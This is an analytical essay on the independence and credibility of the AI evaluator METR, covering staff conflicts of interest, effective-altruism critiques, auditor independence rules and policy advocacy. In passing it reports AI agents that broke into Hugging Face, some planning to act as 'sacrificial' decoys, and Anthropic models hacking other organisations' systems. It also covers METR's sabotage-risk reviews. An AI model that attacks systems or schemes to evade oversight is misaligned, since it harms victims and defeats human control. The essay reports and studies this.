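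There is better evidence that METR's staff ties don't stop it from criticising Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this conclusion. METR objected to the quality of the argument, which doesn't mean it thought the risk was high. When it published the review in May 2026, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A reviewer who mainly wanted to please former or future colleagues could easily have avoided this dispute.

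### The Hugging Face investigation

Family ties matter to an official only if they connect an evaluator to the subject of an assessment. The clearest public example is the investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, where one of the lead investigators is married to Christiano.

The dates support METR's reply that Christiano joined OpenAI's board afterwards. The investigators first visited OpenAI on 29 July and finished their last visit on 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, two weeks before OpenAI announced his appointment.

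But companies usually take more than a day to choose a director. If Christiano was already discussing the post with OpenAI in early August, and the investigator knew, the conflict predated the appointment. Neither METR's reply nor the foundation's announcement gives the date those discussions began. METR could settle the matter by publishing that date and explaining what the investigator knew at the time.

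Nothing in the findings suggests that the marriage softened them, and lawmakers used the findings against OpenAI. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders had affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. That pressure came from METR's position as an organisation, and would also have affected an investigator with no connection to OpenAI's board.

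METR has also disclosed that its staff have social ties to people at AI companies and share an office with company staff. People who eat lunch together exchange useful information and may correct each other's mistakes, but they may also find it awkward to accuse each other of negligence. Such ties are too common in the field to disqualify everyone who has them, but an official would want to know if a reviewer was a close friend of the person whose work she was reviewing.

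### METR's conflict of interest policy

METR calls the accuracy and impartiality of its company assessments its "highest priority". It promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any remaining ones in the assessment. For example, it might move someone to another project or have them sell their shares to mitigate a conflict.

METR's staff apply the reasonable-outsider test that Bak-Coleman quoted by writing down the full details of any potential conflict of interest among the people working on an assessment, along with what each person contributed. They then consider how an outsider who read this would react.

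This is a demanding test. It covers friendship, marriage, shares and past jobs without needing a separate rule for each, and METR can't pass just by being sure of its own honesty. Including each person's contribution is also sensible, because a former Anthropic employee who explained how the company stores its training records is less of a worry than one who wrote the verdict.

In the Hugging Face case, METR would have had to write that one of three investigators was married to OpenAI's former head of alignment research. Many readers would probably have accepted this, since he had left in 2021. Far fewer would have accepted it if METR had added that he was about to join the board. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on what METR knew, and on whether staff must report a spouse's job negotiations as well as a spouse's job.

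The test's main weakness is that METR applies it to itself. Its staff have to guess how a stranger would react to people the staff know and trust, while working to a deadline with few replacements available. They are likely to overestimate the stranger's confidence. METR could ask a few outsiders, including some of its critics, to read the notes and answer the test's question themselves.

Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who could see it more closely. When the researchers paid advisers for accurate estimates, the advisers suggested $16.48 on average. When they paid advisers for high estimates and kept this secret, the average rose to $20.16. When they told the volunteers about the payments, the average rose to $24.16. The advisers may have felt free to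 exaggerate once the volunteers had been warned, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

An evaluator who publishes under her own name has more to lose than a student in a coin-guessing game. But the experiment is still a reason for METR to prefer replacing a conflicted reviewer over keeping her and disclosing the conflict in a note.

### How financial auditors handle the same ties

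Auditors of American public companies have followed detailed independence rules for decades. The SEC's rules apply to the audit team, its supervisors and some other staff at the firm. They don't apply to METR, but they show how a stricter profession would treat some of METR's arrangements.

| Rule for auditors | Comparable case at METR | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| A team member's spouse may not sit on the client's board, either now or during the period under audit | A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Christiano | The August report would pass on the known dates. A new assessment of OpenAI by the same investigator would fail. |
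| A client's former employee may not help audit any period in which she worked there | Benton moved from Anthropic to METR | It would fail if he reviewed Anthropic's conduct during his time there. |
| Team members and their immediate families may not own shares in the client | An evaluator keeps shares in a former employer | It would fail if she worked on that company's assessment. |
| A firm may not audit its own work | METR staff informally commented on drafts of Anthropic's 2025 risk report before METR reviewed it | It would probably pass, because auditors may suggest corrections but may not prepare the accounts. |

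METR could therefore keep its staff and still satisfy most of these rules by choosing who works on what. The rules let an audit firm hire a client's former employees but bar them from auditing the periods in which they worked for the client. Benton could work on evaluations of OpenAI immediately, although someone who had just left Anthropic might have opinions about its main rival.

This would be harder for METR than for a large audit firm, which has thousands of accountants to choose from. METR lists about 25 technical staff and had already embedded six evaluators at Anthropic alone. If several people had to stay off each company's assessments, METR might have to send a less skilled reviewer to avoid a small conflict.

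Besides its specific rules, the SEC has a general standard, under which an auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that she couldn't be impartial. This resembles METR's test, and regulators have applied it to personal relationships. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two partners' relationships with executives at companies the firm audited, one romantic and the other an unusually close friendship. METR's test is at least as strict on paper, because it covers any material loss of trust, but no regulator can fine METR for misjudging whether it has met the test.

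Auditors also have a cooling-off rule, which Congress introduced in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. If someone from the audit team becomes the client's chief executive, finance chief or similar, the firm can't audit that client for a year. This discourages companies from hiring their auditors for these posts, because a public company must have an audit and would have to find another firm to do it.

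The same rule could backfire with AI evaluators. Most AI companies can choose whether to let METR evaluate them. A developer that disliked METR's reviews could hire the lead reviewer, and the rule would then bar METR from reviewing that developer for a year.

American rating agencies follow a rule that would suit METR better. When an analyst leaves to work for a company she recently rated, the agency must review her work on that company's ratings from the previous year and correct any rating that the conflict influenced. METR could do the same whenever an evaluator left for a developer. A second person would have to recheck the evaluator's recent judgements about that developer, but METR could keep evaluating the company.

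## How has the link to effective altruism affected governments' trust?

Evaluators can sell their shares and stay off reviews of their former employers but still share their colleagues' opinions. Since 2023, critics of AI safety groups have repeatedly raised the influence of effective altruism (EA), which they say has given the field a shared outlook and much of its funding. They fear that officials who take these groups' advice adopt that outlook without noticing.

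Effective altruism began with charitable giving. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. AI became a major cause for the movement partly through "longtermists", who think protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

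A researcher may be linked to effective altruism through a donor, a student society she once joined, her friends or her own convictions. Only her convictions directly affect how she interprets test results, but critics tend to treat all four links as the same.

### Fellows, drafters and a letter to NIST

In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, was paying AI fellows to work in federal agencies and congressional offices. Some worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which both handle AI bills. Critics told Politico that the fellows might lead Congress to focus on remote catastrophes and to favour licensing rules that would suit OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon denied promoting any policy agenda.

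Congress has long accepted staff whose salaries are paid by outside funders. That December, Politico reported that another fellowship, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, was using money from companies including Google and Microsoft to place AI staff. A senator who rejected a Horizon fellow because of her funder might therefore have taken a fellow funded by AI companies instead.

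Politico's next article on EA, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* (2023), reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, along with dozens of Biden's other orders, so he probably didn't single it out because of RAND.

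On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, sent a related complaint to NIST. They had learned that NIST's new AI Safety Institute planned to fund research by outside organisations, and they asked how it would choose them. Press reports named RAND as an expected partner.

The letter harshly criticized AI safety research in general. It said the field's findings were often "self-referential", meaning that researchers cited one another and seldom revised their work in response to outside experts. It also criticized the field for claims without evidence, secrecy, tests that didn't measure what they were supposed to, and work that had skipped peer review.

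Members of both parties made these complaints, which were about scientific quality and which a researcher could answer without renouncing any belief. The members asked NIST to be open about its choices and to hold grant recipients to normal scientific standards, but didn't ask it to shun anyone with links to EA. In February 2024 NIST launched a research consortium of more than 200 organisations, including METR. The letter was not the reason for the consortium's breadth, because NIST had invited applications before receiving it. Some NIST staff objected to Paul Christiano's links to EA, but he was still appointed.

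### David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

In a post on X in October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, describing his fears about AI.

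Sacks also accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in a long statement that its models weren't politically biased, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He supported Trump's AI Action Plan and pointed to a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*.

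Party politics also affected trust. Sacks had taken Anthropic's hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that it wouldn't go along with his agenda, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*.

RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026) makes the economic argument more carefully, noting that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford audits and licences more easily than a new rival can. The article accepts that advanced AI carries some risk, but asks whether Anthropic's altruism and its commercial interest are "aligned a bit too neatly".

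This suspicion is reasonable, and how much it matters depends on the rule. Illinois's audit requirement exempts small start-ups, so it gives Anthropic no advantage over them, though it might give Anthropic an advantage over a company just above the revenue threshold.

The charge is also about a company's profits, and METR makes none from regulation. To extend it to METR, a critic needs something like the economist Bruce Yandle's account of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they profited from illegal sales. If Anthropic is the bootlegger, METR could be the Baptist, sincere but still useful to a company that wants the rule for other reasons. But a sincere supporter can also be right about the danger, so an official still has to look at the evidence.

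Sacks continued his attack in August 2026, claiming that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the limits the company placed on military use of its models, and Anthropic sued in March 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blamed effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" for an attempt to strong-arm the military, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). Hegseth's dispute was with a supplier over what the military could do with its product, and had little to do with whether officials believed anyone's safety tests.

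### The dispute over METR in September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that every leading AI company give "employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators "such as METR". He committed Anthropic to doing so, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison implied a larger role for METR than it had claimed, and one that no government had assigned to it.

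The essay came out as the administration was starting to criticise EA by name. That week the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Scribner reported that Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations linked to EA.

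*Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026), published in the New York Post on 15 September, said that METR claimed to be fully independent but traced its roots to "key figures in Effective Altruism". The article described METR's people as globalists who believe in open borders. *„Altruismul Eficient”, ideologia „Woke” și schemele șefilor AI* (Arvinte, 2026), a Romanian retelling, gives more of the detail, which was largely about staff members' marriages, former colleagues and time at Oxford. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, had been involved with EA as a student.

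Conservative outlets repeated the story the next day. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) claimed that these connections created opportunities for "evaluation bias, moral dilemmas, fraud, and corruption", but it didn't identify any METR finding that they had affected. It also reported that METR had just begun an eight-week investigation of four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems, which made METR's reputation more important.

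Much of this biography is accurate, and METR did grow out of Christiano's research centre. The argument about political opinions is weaker. Forlini reports that some members of EA have advocated open borders and that about 70% of members leaned left in a 2024 survey. A survey of the movement doesn't show what METR's staff think about immigration, and it's hard to see how their views on it would change their count of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But a Republican official might reasonably wonder whether people who vote differently from her also want more regulation than she does.

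Townhall's *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* (2026) used METR's connections to argue that the government should enforce existing laws on fraud, price fixing and discrimination instead of creating a new federal AI regulator. That policy has serious supporters, but METR's ties to EA are no argument for it, because if METR is biased, the government could find or set up a better evaluator.

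Forlini suggests that opponents of regulation were attacking EA to discredit public worry about AI before it led to legislation. If so, the attacks hadn't worked by late September, when 63% of Americans polled by Politico saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo attacking effective altruism (EA) circulated in the White House. A political adviser to Trump who didn't work at the White House wrote the memo, claiming that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' concern for animal welfare. Its main target was Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, whom it described as one of the movement's founders. He has denied being a member, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said that she doesn't identify with the term.

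EA has critics among Democrats too. One Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous. The donor had invested in an AI company, and so had a financial conflict of interest.

### Did any government body exclude METR?

No government body is known to have excluded METR over its links to effective altruism (EA). The serving officials who criticised EA on the record were attacking the movement in general, or Anthropic. Those who doubted the evaluators spoke to Curi anonymously. Sacks publicly questioned METR's independence, but he no longer ran AI policy at the time.

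On 30 September, two weeks after the Post's article, METR's president testified before a subcommittee of the Republican-controlled Senate. METR continued to list the European AI Office and UK AISI among its government connections. The White House Accord required an outside auditor or evaluator but did not restrict who could serve based on their beliefs or associations.

Anthropic announced Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, while it was still in talks with METR, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and they probably didn't arrange such a large deal in the three days after the Post's article. The article is therefore unlikely to have led Anthropic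 to choose a partner with no connection to EA.

The choice also shows that an official learns little from the absence of a link to EA. Anthropic was paying Accenture directly, while METR intended to use its own money. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". Their minimum conditions included having no other significant commercial business with AI companies and accepting no payment that depended on the findings, but apparently no test of philosophical belief.

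METR's employees started work in Anthropic's offices in October. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. One of them, Apollo, also has roots in effective altruism, having started under the sponsorship of Rethink Priorities. OpenAI said publicly that the work would support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI was thus using METR to help keep its promise to Trump, two months after his allies had made METR's associations a national story.

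This is weaker evidence of government trust than it may appear. The companies chose METR, as a critic who thinks they and METR belong to the same circle would have expected. An official who distrusts METR also doesn't need to ban it. She can ignore its reports or invite someone else to the next meeting without anyone outside her office knowing. The White House had even less reason to exclude METR formally, because under the Accord the auditor reports to the company's own board.

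### How shared beliefs could bias the evidence

The critics' best argument is that people who already think AI could escape human control are more likely than others to take a job testing for it. They then choose tests that look for it and ask colleagues who share their view to check the results. This argument doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest, or on effective altruists' views about shrimp or open borders. The House members' word "self-referential" describes the problem well, as does Bass's (2026) phrase "ideological monoculture", though his claims about METR's money in the same post are much weaker.

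A reader's beliefs matter most when a result is ambiguous. METR reported that some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys. A reader who expects AI systems to scheme will see a strategy, while another may think that a model trained on human writing was imitating a war story. Both may accept the whole transcript and still find the other's interpretation unconvincing.

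A list of donors won't reveal the bias of a researcher who has been convinced since university that advanced AI will probably end in disaster. That researcher may own no shares, have no friends at Anthropic and work for a modest salary.

Shared beliefs also make agreement less informative. For example, consider three hypothetical evaluators who each wrongly call 20% of safe models dangerous. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will misjudge the same safe model only 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous warning is hard to dismiss. But if half of each evaluator's mistakes come from one shared assumption, all three will be wrong together about 10% of the time. Each evaluator is as accurate as before, but an official who treats their judgments as independent will be far too confident when they agree.

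The bias could also make evaluators lenient. An evaluator who shares Anthropic's belief that dangerous technology is safer in the hands of careful companies might go easy on a company she considers careful. This would explain why some critics call METR alarmist and others call it lenient.

An official who thinks the danger from AI is a hoax will also be influenced by that belief when choosing tests and interpreting ambiguous transcripts, so replacing METR with sceptics would change the direction of the bias without removing it. Governments would do better to have people with different expectations examine the same evidence.

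### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics on the left worry more about regulation of the wrong things than about over-regulation. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, researchers known for their work on the harms of language models, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers drawn from longtermism and neglected existing ones, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies.

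In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. These participants became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about harms such as bias and misinformation.

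Members of the public can apparently worry about both catastrophe and other problems, but the experiments don't settle whether work on catastrophe takes money and officials' time from the rest. That could happen without changing anybody's opinion, because a government office with 40 staff can't study everything at once and a foundation can't fund every proposal. For example, a minister who spends her only AI meeting of the month on loss of control can't use it to discuss tenants whom an automated system has wrongly refused.

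METR's narrow focus isn't a fault in itself, just as an organisation that measures air pollution isn't biased for ignoring the water supply. But the focus becomes a problem if officials mistake METR's list of concerns for a complete one. The European Commission partly avoided this by giving sociotechnical risks their own lot in its 2025 tender. A government that buys only the research EA donors already support would inherit the donors' priorities, even if every study were sound.

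The distinction between present and future harms has also become less clear. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into a real company, the sort of behaviour METR had been studying for years while critics called it speculative. The attack counted in METR's favour, though it doesn't show that METR's more extreme worries are correct.

### Can readers check the work whatever its author believes?

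Defenders of the evaluators reply that if METR publishes what it did, others can look for mistakes, and that whether there are any doesn't depend on which student societies the evaluators belonged to. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point when METR's staff moved into Anthropic. She thought that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

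People do check METR's work. Its best-known product is a graph of the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. People who expect rapid AI progress often cite it. In 2026 Transformer, a news site about AI, ran an article, *Against the METR graph*, which argued that the benchmark's design wasn't good enough to justify its influence. Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Bass accuses of promoting "AI Doom" on behalf of the same network as METR. The article is evidence that the organizations Bass groups together aren't a monoculture.

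When METR revised its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, it published both the original and the updated version, with an appendix on the differences. This makes it easier for readers to tell whether a change was based on new information or only softened the tone.

Some evidence suggests that even sceptics of AI risk would accept METR's findings. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics debated the subject for about eight weeks. They ended almost as far apart as they had started. The typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the typical sceptic at about 0.1%. But the events that would have moved both groups most included a finding by METR, or a similar organisation, that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources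 and avoid shutdown.

The institute that ran that study has received money from Open Philanthropy. The sceptics in the study were mostly skilled forecasters who held no public office, and an official who has publicly called the danger a hoax may be harder to persuade.

The reply also covers only part of the problem. Readers can check a published method, but not a test that nobody thought of running. METR's reviews of companies rely partly on confidential documents, which outsiders can't examine. The reviews also often end with an overall judgement in words, such as "very low but not negligible". Two careful reviewers could read the same file and choose different words, and their prior beliefs probably partly influence that choice.

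Officials should trust different parts of a METR report to different degrees. They need little trust in the author to accept a count of agents or a score on a public task. They need more to accept the report's verdict, and they might want to see whether a reviewer with quite different expectations would reach the same verdict.

### Findings that cut against alarm

If METR's beliefs determined its results, it should rarely publish anything that made AI look weak or safe. It has done so several times.

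*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the best-known case, a trial in which METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for about five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

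The result was awkward for anyone who expected AI to speed up its own development soon, which is one of the main ways METR fears humans could lose control of AI. METR published it prominently anyway, and sceptics of AI cited it widely. Random assignment also gave the researchers' beliefs little chance to affect the measurement.

In a February 2026 follow-up, METR reported that developers from the original trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, although the uncertainty range included a small slowdown. For newly recruited developers, the estimated speedup was only 4%. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because some developers had refused to take part, or had held back tasks, rather than work without AI.

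This explanation is plausible, since people who benefit most from a tool are the least willing to give it up. But it is also the kind of reasoning that concerns critics, because METR interpreted doubtful data as pointing to more powerful AI, as its general outlook would predict. METR explained its reasoning and called the data unreliable, so readers can judge for themselves. A critic would need to show that METR is less willing to make such allowances when they would make AI look less powerful.

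In June 2026 METR judged that OpenAI's powerful new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would not be able to fully automate AI research. An alarmist evaluator could easily have hinted otherwise. If officials think METR leans towards alarm, they should find this judgement especially persuasive because it goes against that leaning, just as a company's warning about its own model is persuasive because it goes against the company's interests. Sacks could consistently rely on METR's reassurances while rejecting its warnings, but not ignore both.

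The judgement set a high bar, though. A model that falls well short of doing all AI research by itself can still speed it up a great deal, or be dangerous in some other way. Someone who believes disaster is a few years away can also accurately report "not yet".

METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model's own misconduct leading to a catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. It found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR thus treated the lack of major incidents as evidence of lower risk, which a committed ideologue might have resisted.

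The same finding is convenient for Anthropic, so it is stronger evidence against the charge of alarmism than against the charge of favouritism. METR later refused to endorse Anthropic's argument about automated research, which counts more against the charge of favouritism. Together, the two reviews are hard to reconcile with the view that METR always sounds the alarm or always protects Anthropic.

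A handful of METR's findings, chosen because they weigh against alarm, can't rule out a smaller bias, because they don't show how often its other findings lean towards alarm. They also don't answer the complaint about METR's choice of topics, since all these studies concern AI's capabilities or the danger of losing control of it, which are the subjects one would expect METR to choose.

A better test would compare all of METR's published judgements about what models can and can't do with what happened after the models were released. If METR were alarmist, its errors would mostly overstate what the models could do, while the errors of an evaluator with no link to EA, such as Booz Allen, would not. METR could make the comparison easier by writing down before each assessment which results would worry it and which would reassure it. Its beliefs would then have less influence on how it interpreted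 the results.

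## Can an organisation argue for policy and still be believed?

An evaluator's policy recommendations may make officials doubt its measurements, because the recommendations reveal beliefs that officials could otherwise only guess at. The evaluator could avoid this suspicion by never giving advice, but officials would then get their advice from someone else, often AI companies.

### How far each organisation goes

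Epoch AI keeps the greatest distance from policy. It doesn't lobby or make policy recommendations, and calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good for the world, a question that divides its staff. It will, however, point out a policy's consequences. It gives the example of a regulation that covers developers who use more than a set amount of computing power. Epoch might estimate how many developers the regulation would affect, and add that the government would have to raise the threshold to keep that number small.

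METR publishes evidence and also gives advice. In January 2025 it argued that testing models before release isn't an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public can use it. That June it set out what companies should disclose about their most advanced models. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, METR described the questions outside investigators should answer after such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Apollo Research also makes policy proposals, but commits to basing them on its own research.

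The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit in San Francisco, has a sister organisation that lobbies, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. American charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying, but the Action Fund's tax category has no such limit. The two organisations keep separate accounts, but a legislator may see little difference between them because they share a name and a cause.

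### Advice that widens or narrows the choice

The political scientist Roger Pielke offers a way to compare these positions in *The Honest Broker* (2007). In his example, a visitor to an unfamiliar town asks where to eat. An "issue advocate" urges her to go to a particular restaurant. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" describes the whole range so that she can choose to suit her taste and budget. A "science arbiter" answers only factual questions, such as which restaurants are open.

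Epoch is closest to the arbiter, and the Action Fund is an issue advocate. METR is harder to place. Its 2025 letter to the White House offered several measures to consider, as a broker might, but a true broker would give equal space to options METR doesn't favour, such as relying on lawsuits after an accident. Pielke thinks a committee whose members disagree usually makes a better broker than any single expert. An evaluator whose staff mostly share one view of AI risk would find it hard to be a broker.

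Pielke objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which experts present a political preference as though science required it, but not to open advocacy. METR would be doing the former if it reported that a model could break into computers and concluded that the government must therefore license developers. That conclusion also depends on how much risk people should accept in exchange for faster progress, and testing models doesn't make anyone an expert on that.

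Facts sometimes nearly settle what to do. In Pielke's example, people who hear that a tornado is approaching all want to live, so a good forecast is most of what they need. He contrasts this with a debate about abortion, where people disagree about values and more data won't bring them together. Stopping AI agents from breaking into companies is more like the tornado, because hardly anyone wants break-ins, while slowing down AI development is more like the abortion debate. METR therefore risks less of its reputation by advising on how to contain agents than on how fast the industry should move.

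Even an evaluator that gives no advice makes value judgements, because it has to choose what to measure. Epoch admits to an "opinionated view" of which questions matter most. In its example of the computing threshold, counting the affected developers draws attention to the burden of regulation. Epoch could instead count the dangerous models that a higher threshold would miss. Both numbers could be accurate, but the first would encourage a legislator to raise the threshold and the second would discourage it.

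### SB 1047 and Gray Swan

In 2024 a Californian bill, SB 1047, strained the combination of research and lobbying. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have imposed safety requirements on developers of very large AI models, including third-party audits. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a sympathetic account, the bill's three co-sponsors were CAIS (through its Action Fund), the youth-led group Encode Justice, and an economic justice organisation.

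Wiener had approached CAIS for help, and CAIS set up the Action Fund partly because it was getting many such inquiries from policymakers. Accounts differ on how much of the bill the Action Fund wrote. Nathan Calvin, then its senior policy counsel, said it gave technical advice and Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Pirate Wires (2024), a technology news site, claimed that the Action Fund had effectively written the bill.

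CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, also co-founded Gray Swan, a company selling AI safety tools. It launched publicly on 16 July, while the bill was before the legislature. Three days later Pirate Wires argued that he might profit from a market he was helping to create. Hendrycks replied that auditors under the bill would check whether a company had done what it promised, much as an accounting firm would, and that Gray Swan had no plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires answered that the auditors would still need test data, which one of Gray Swan's products could supply.

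On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company took no position on the bill and promised never to become a compliance auditor.

This was a good remedy, but it came late. Hendrycks no longer had a financial reason to want the bill, but he had held the stake while his colleagues were helping to draft it. No evidence emerged that the stake had affected the text. A comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a claim that he gave away about $20 million in AI company equity. If that figure is right, it suggests that money wasn't his main motive, but it also means that the conflict of interest was large.

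Many AI researchers own part of a company, but Hendrycks's stake became a public issue because he was promoting a law that might have brought the company customers. An evaluator that argues for mandatory testing has a milder version of the same problem even if nobody there owns shares, because the law would create more work for it.

It's hard to tell whether the affair reduced CAIS's influence. The legislature passed the bill in August, a month after the criticism. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, but his stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Hendrycks also kept an audience abroad, where a conference site run by the Singapore government listed him as a contributor in April 2025. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) noted that he advised Elon Musk's company xAI for a symbolic $1 salary and no equity.

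After the veto, Newsom asked three academics who weren't promoting a bill to lead a working group on advanced AI. Their report, published in June 2025, took no position on any particular legislation. Wiener drew on it when he revised his next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The group may have been persuasive because it stayed neutral, or because the governor had chosen it. One of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, had publicly opposed SB 1047, so taking a side evidently hadn't disqualified her.

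### OpenAI's subpoenas

By August 2025, Calvin had become general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which had three full-time employees and supported SB 53. That month, while the legislature was debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents, Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. By October, OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits critical of it, according to an NBC News count cited by Landymore in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*.

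OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Musk, who accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoena a routine step. He said that the group hadn't fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest.

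Calvin said OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate people who wanted to regulate it. He also said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff. Encode refused to hand over any documents and, according to Calvin, heard nothing more.

Kwon published the list of demands, and *OpenAI #15*, a post by thezvi that is hostile to the company, reproduces it. The demands included the name of every funder of Encode, the amount and date of each contribution, and all documents and communications about SB 53. Kwon said that lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate, and that OpenAI hadn't opposed the bill. But OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements.

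The question about funding was reasonable, and this kind of organisation should expect it from any official who takes independence seriously. A dispute over OpenAI's charitable mission is a much weaker justification for demanding everything about SB 53. Some of OpenAI's suspicions also rested on thin evidence. It suspected another group of links to Musk because a company called Tesla Place, LLC owned the house where the group's chair lived. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, the couple behind the company had named it after their street.

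Tyler Johnston, whose group the Midas Project also received a subpoena, said he would gladly have told OpenAI that he had no money from Musk. He objected to having to list the journalists, congressional offices and former employees he had talked to. He later said insurers had refused to cover his organisation because of the publicity. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that a judge dismissed Musk's own case in May 2026 because he had sued too late.

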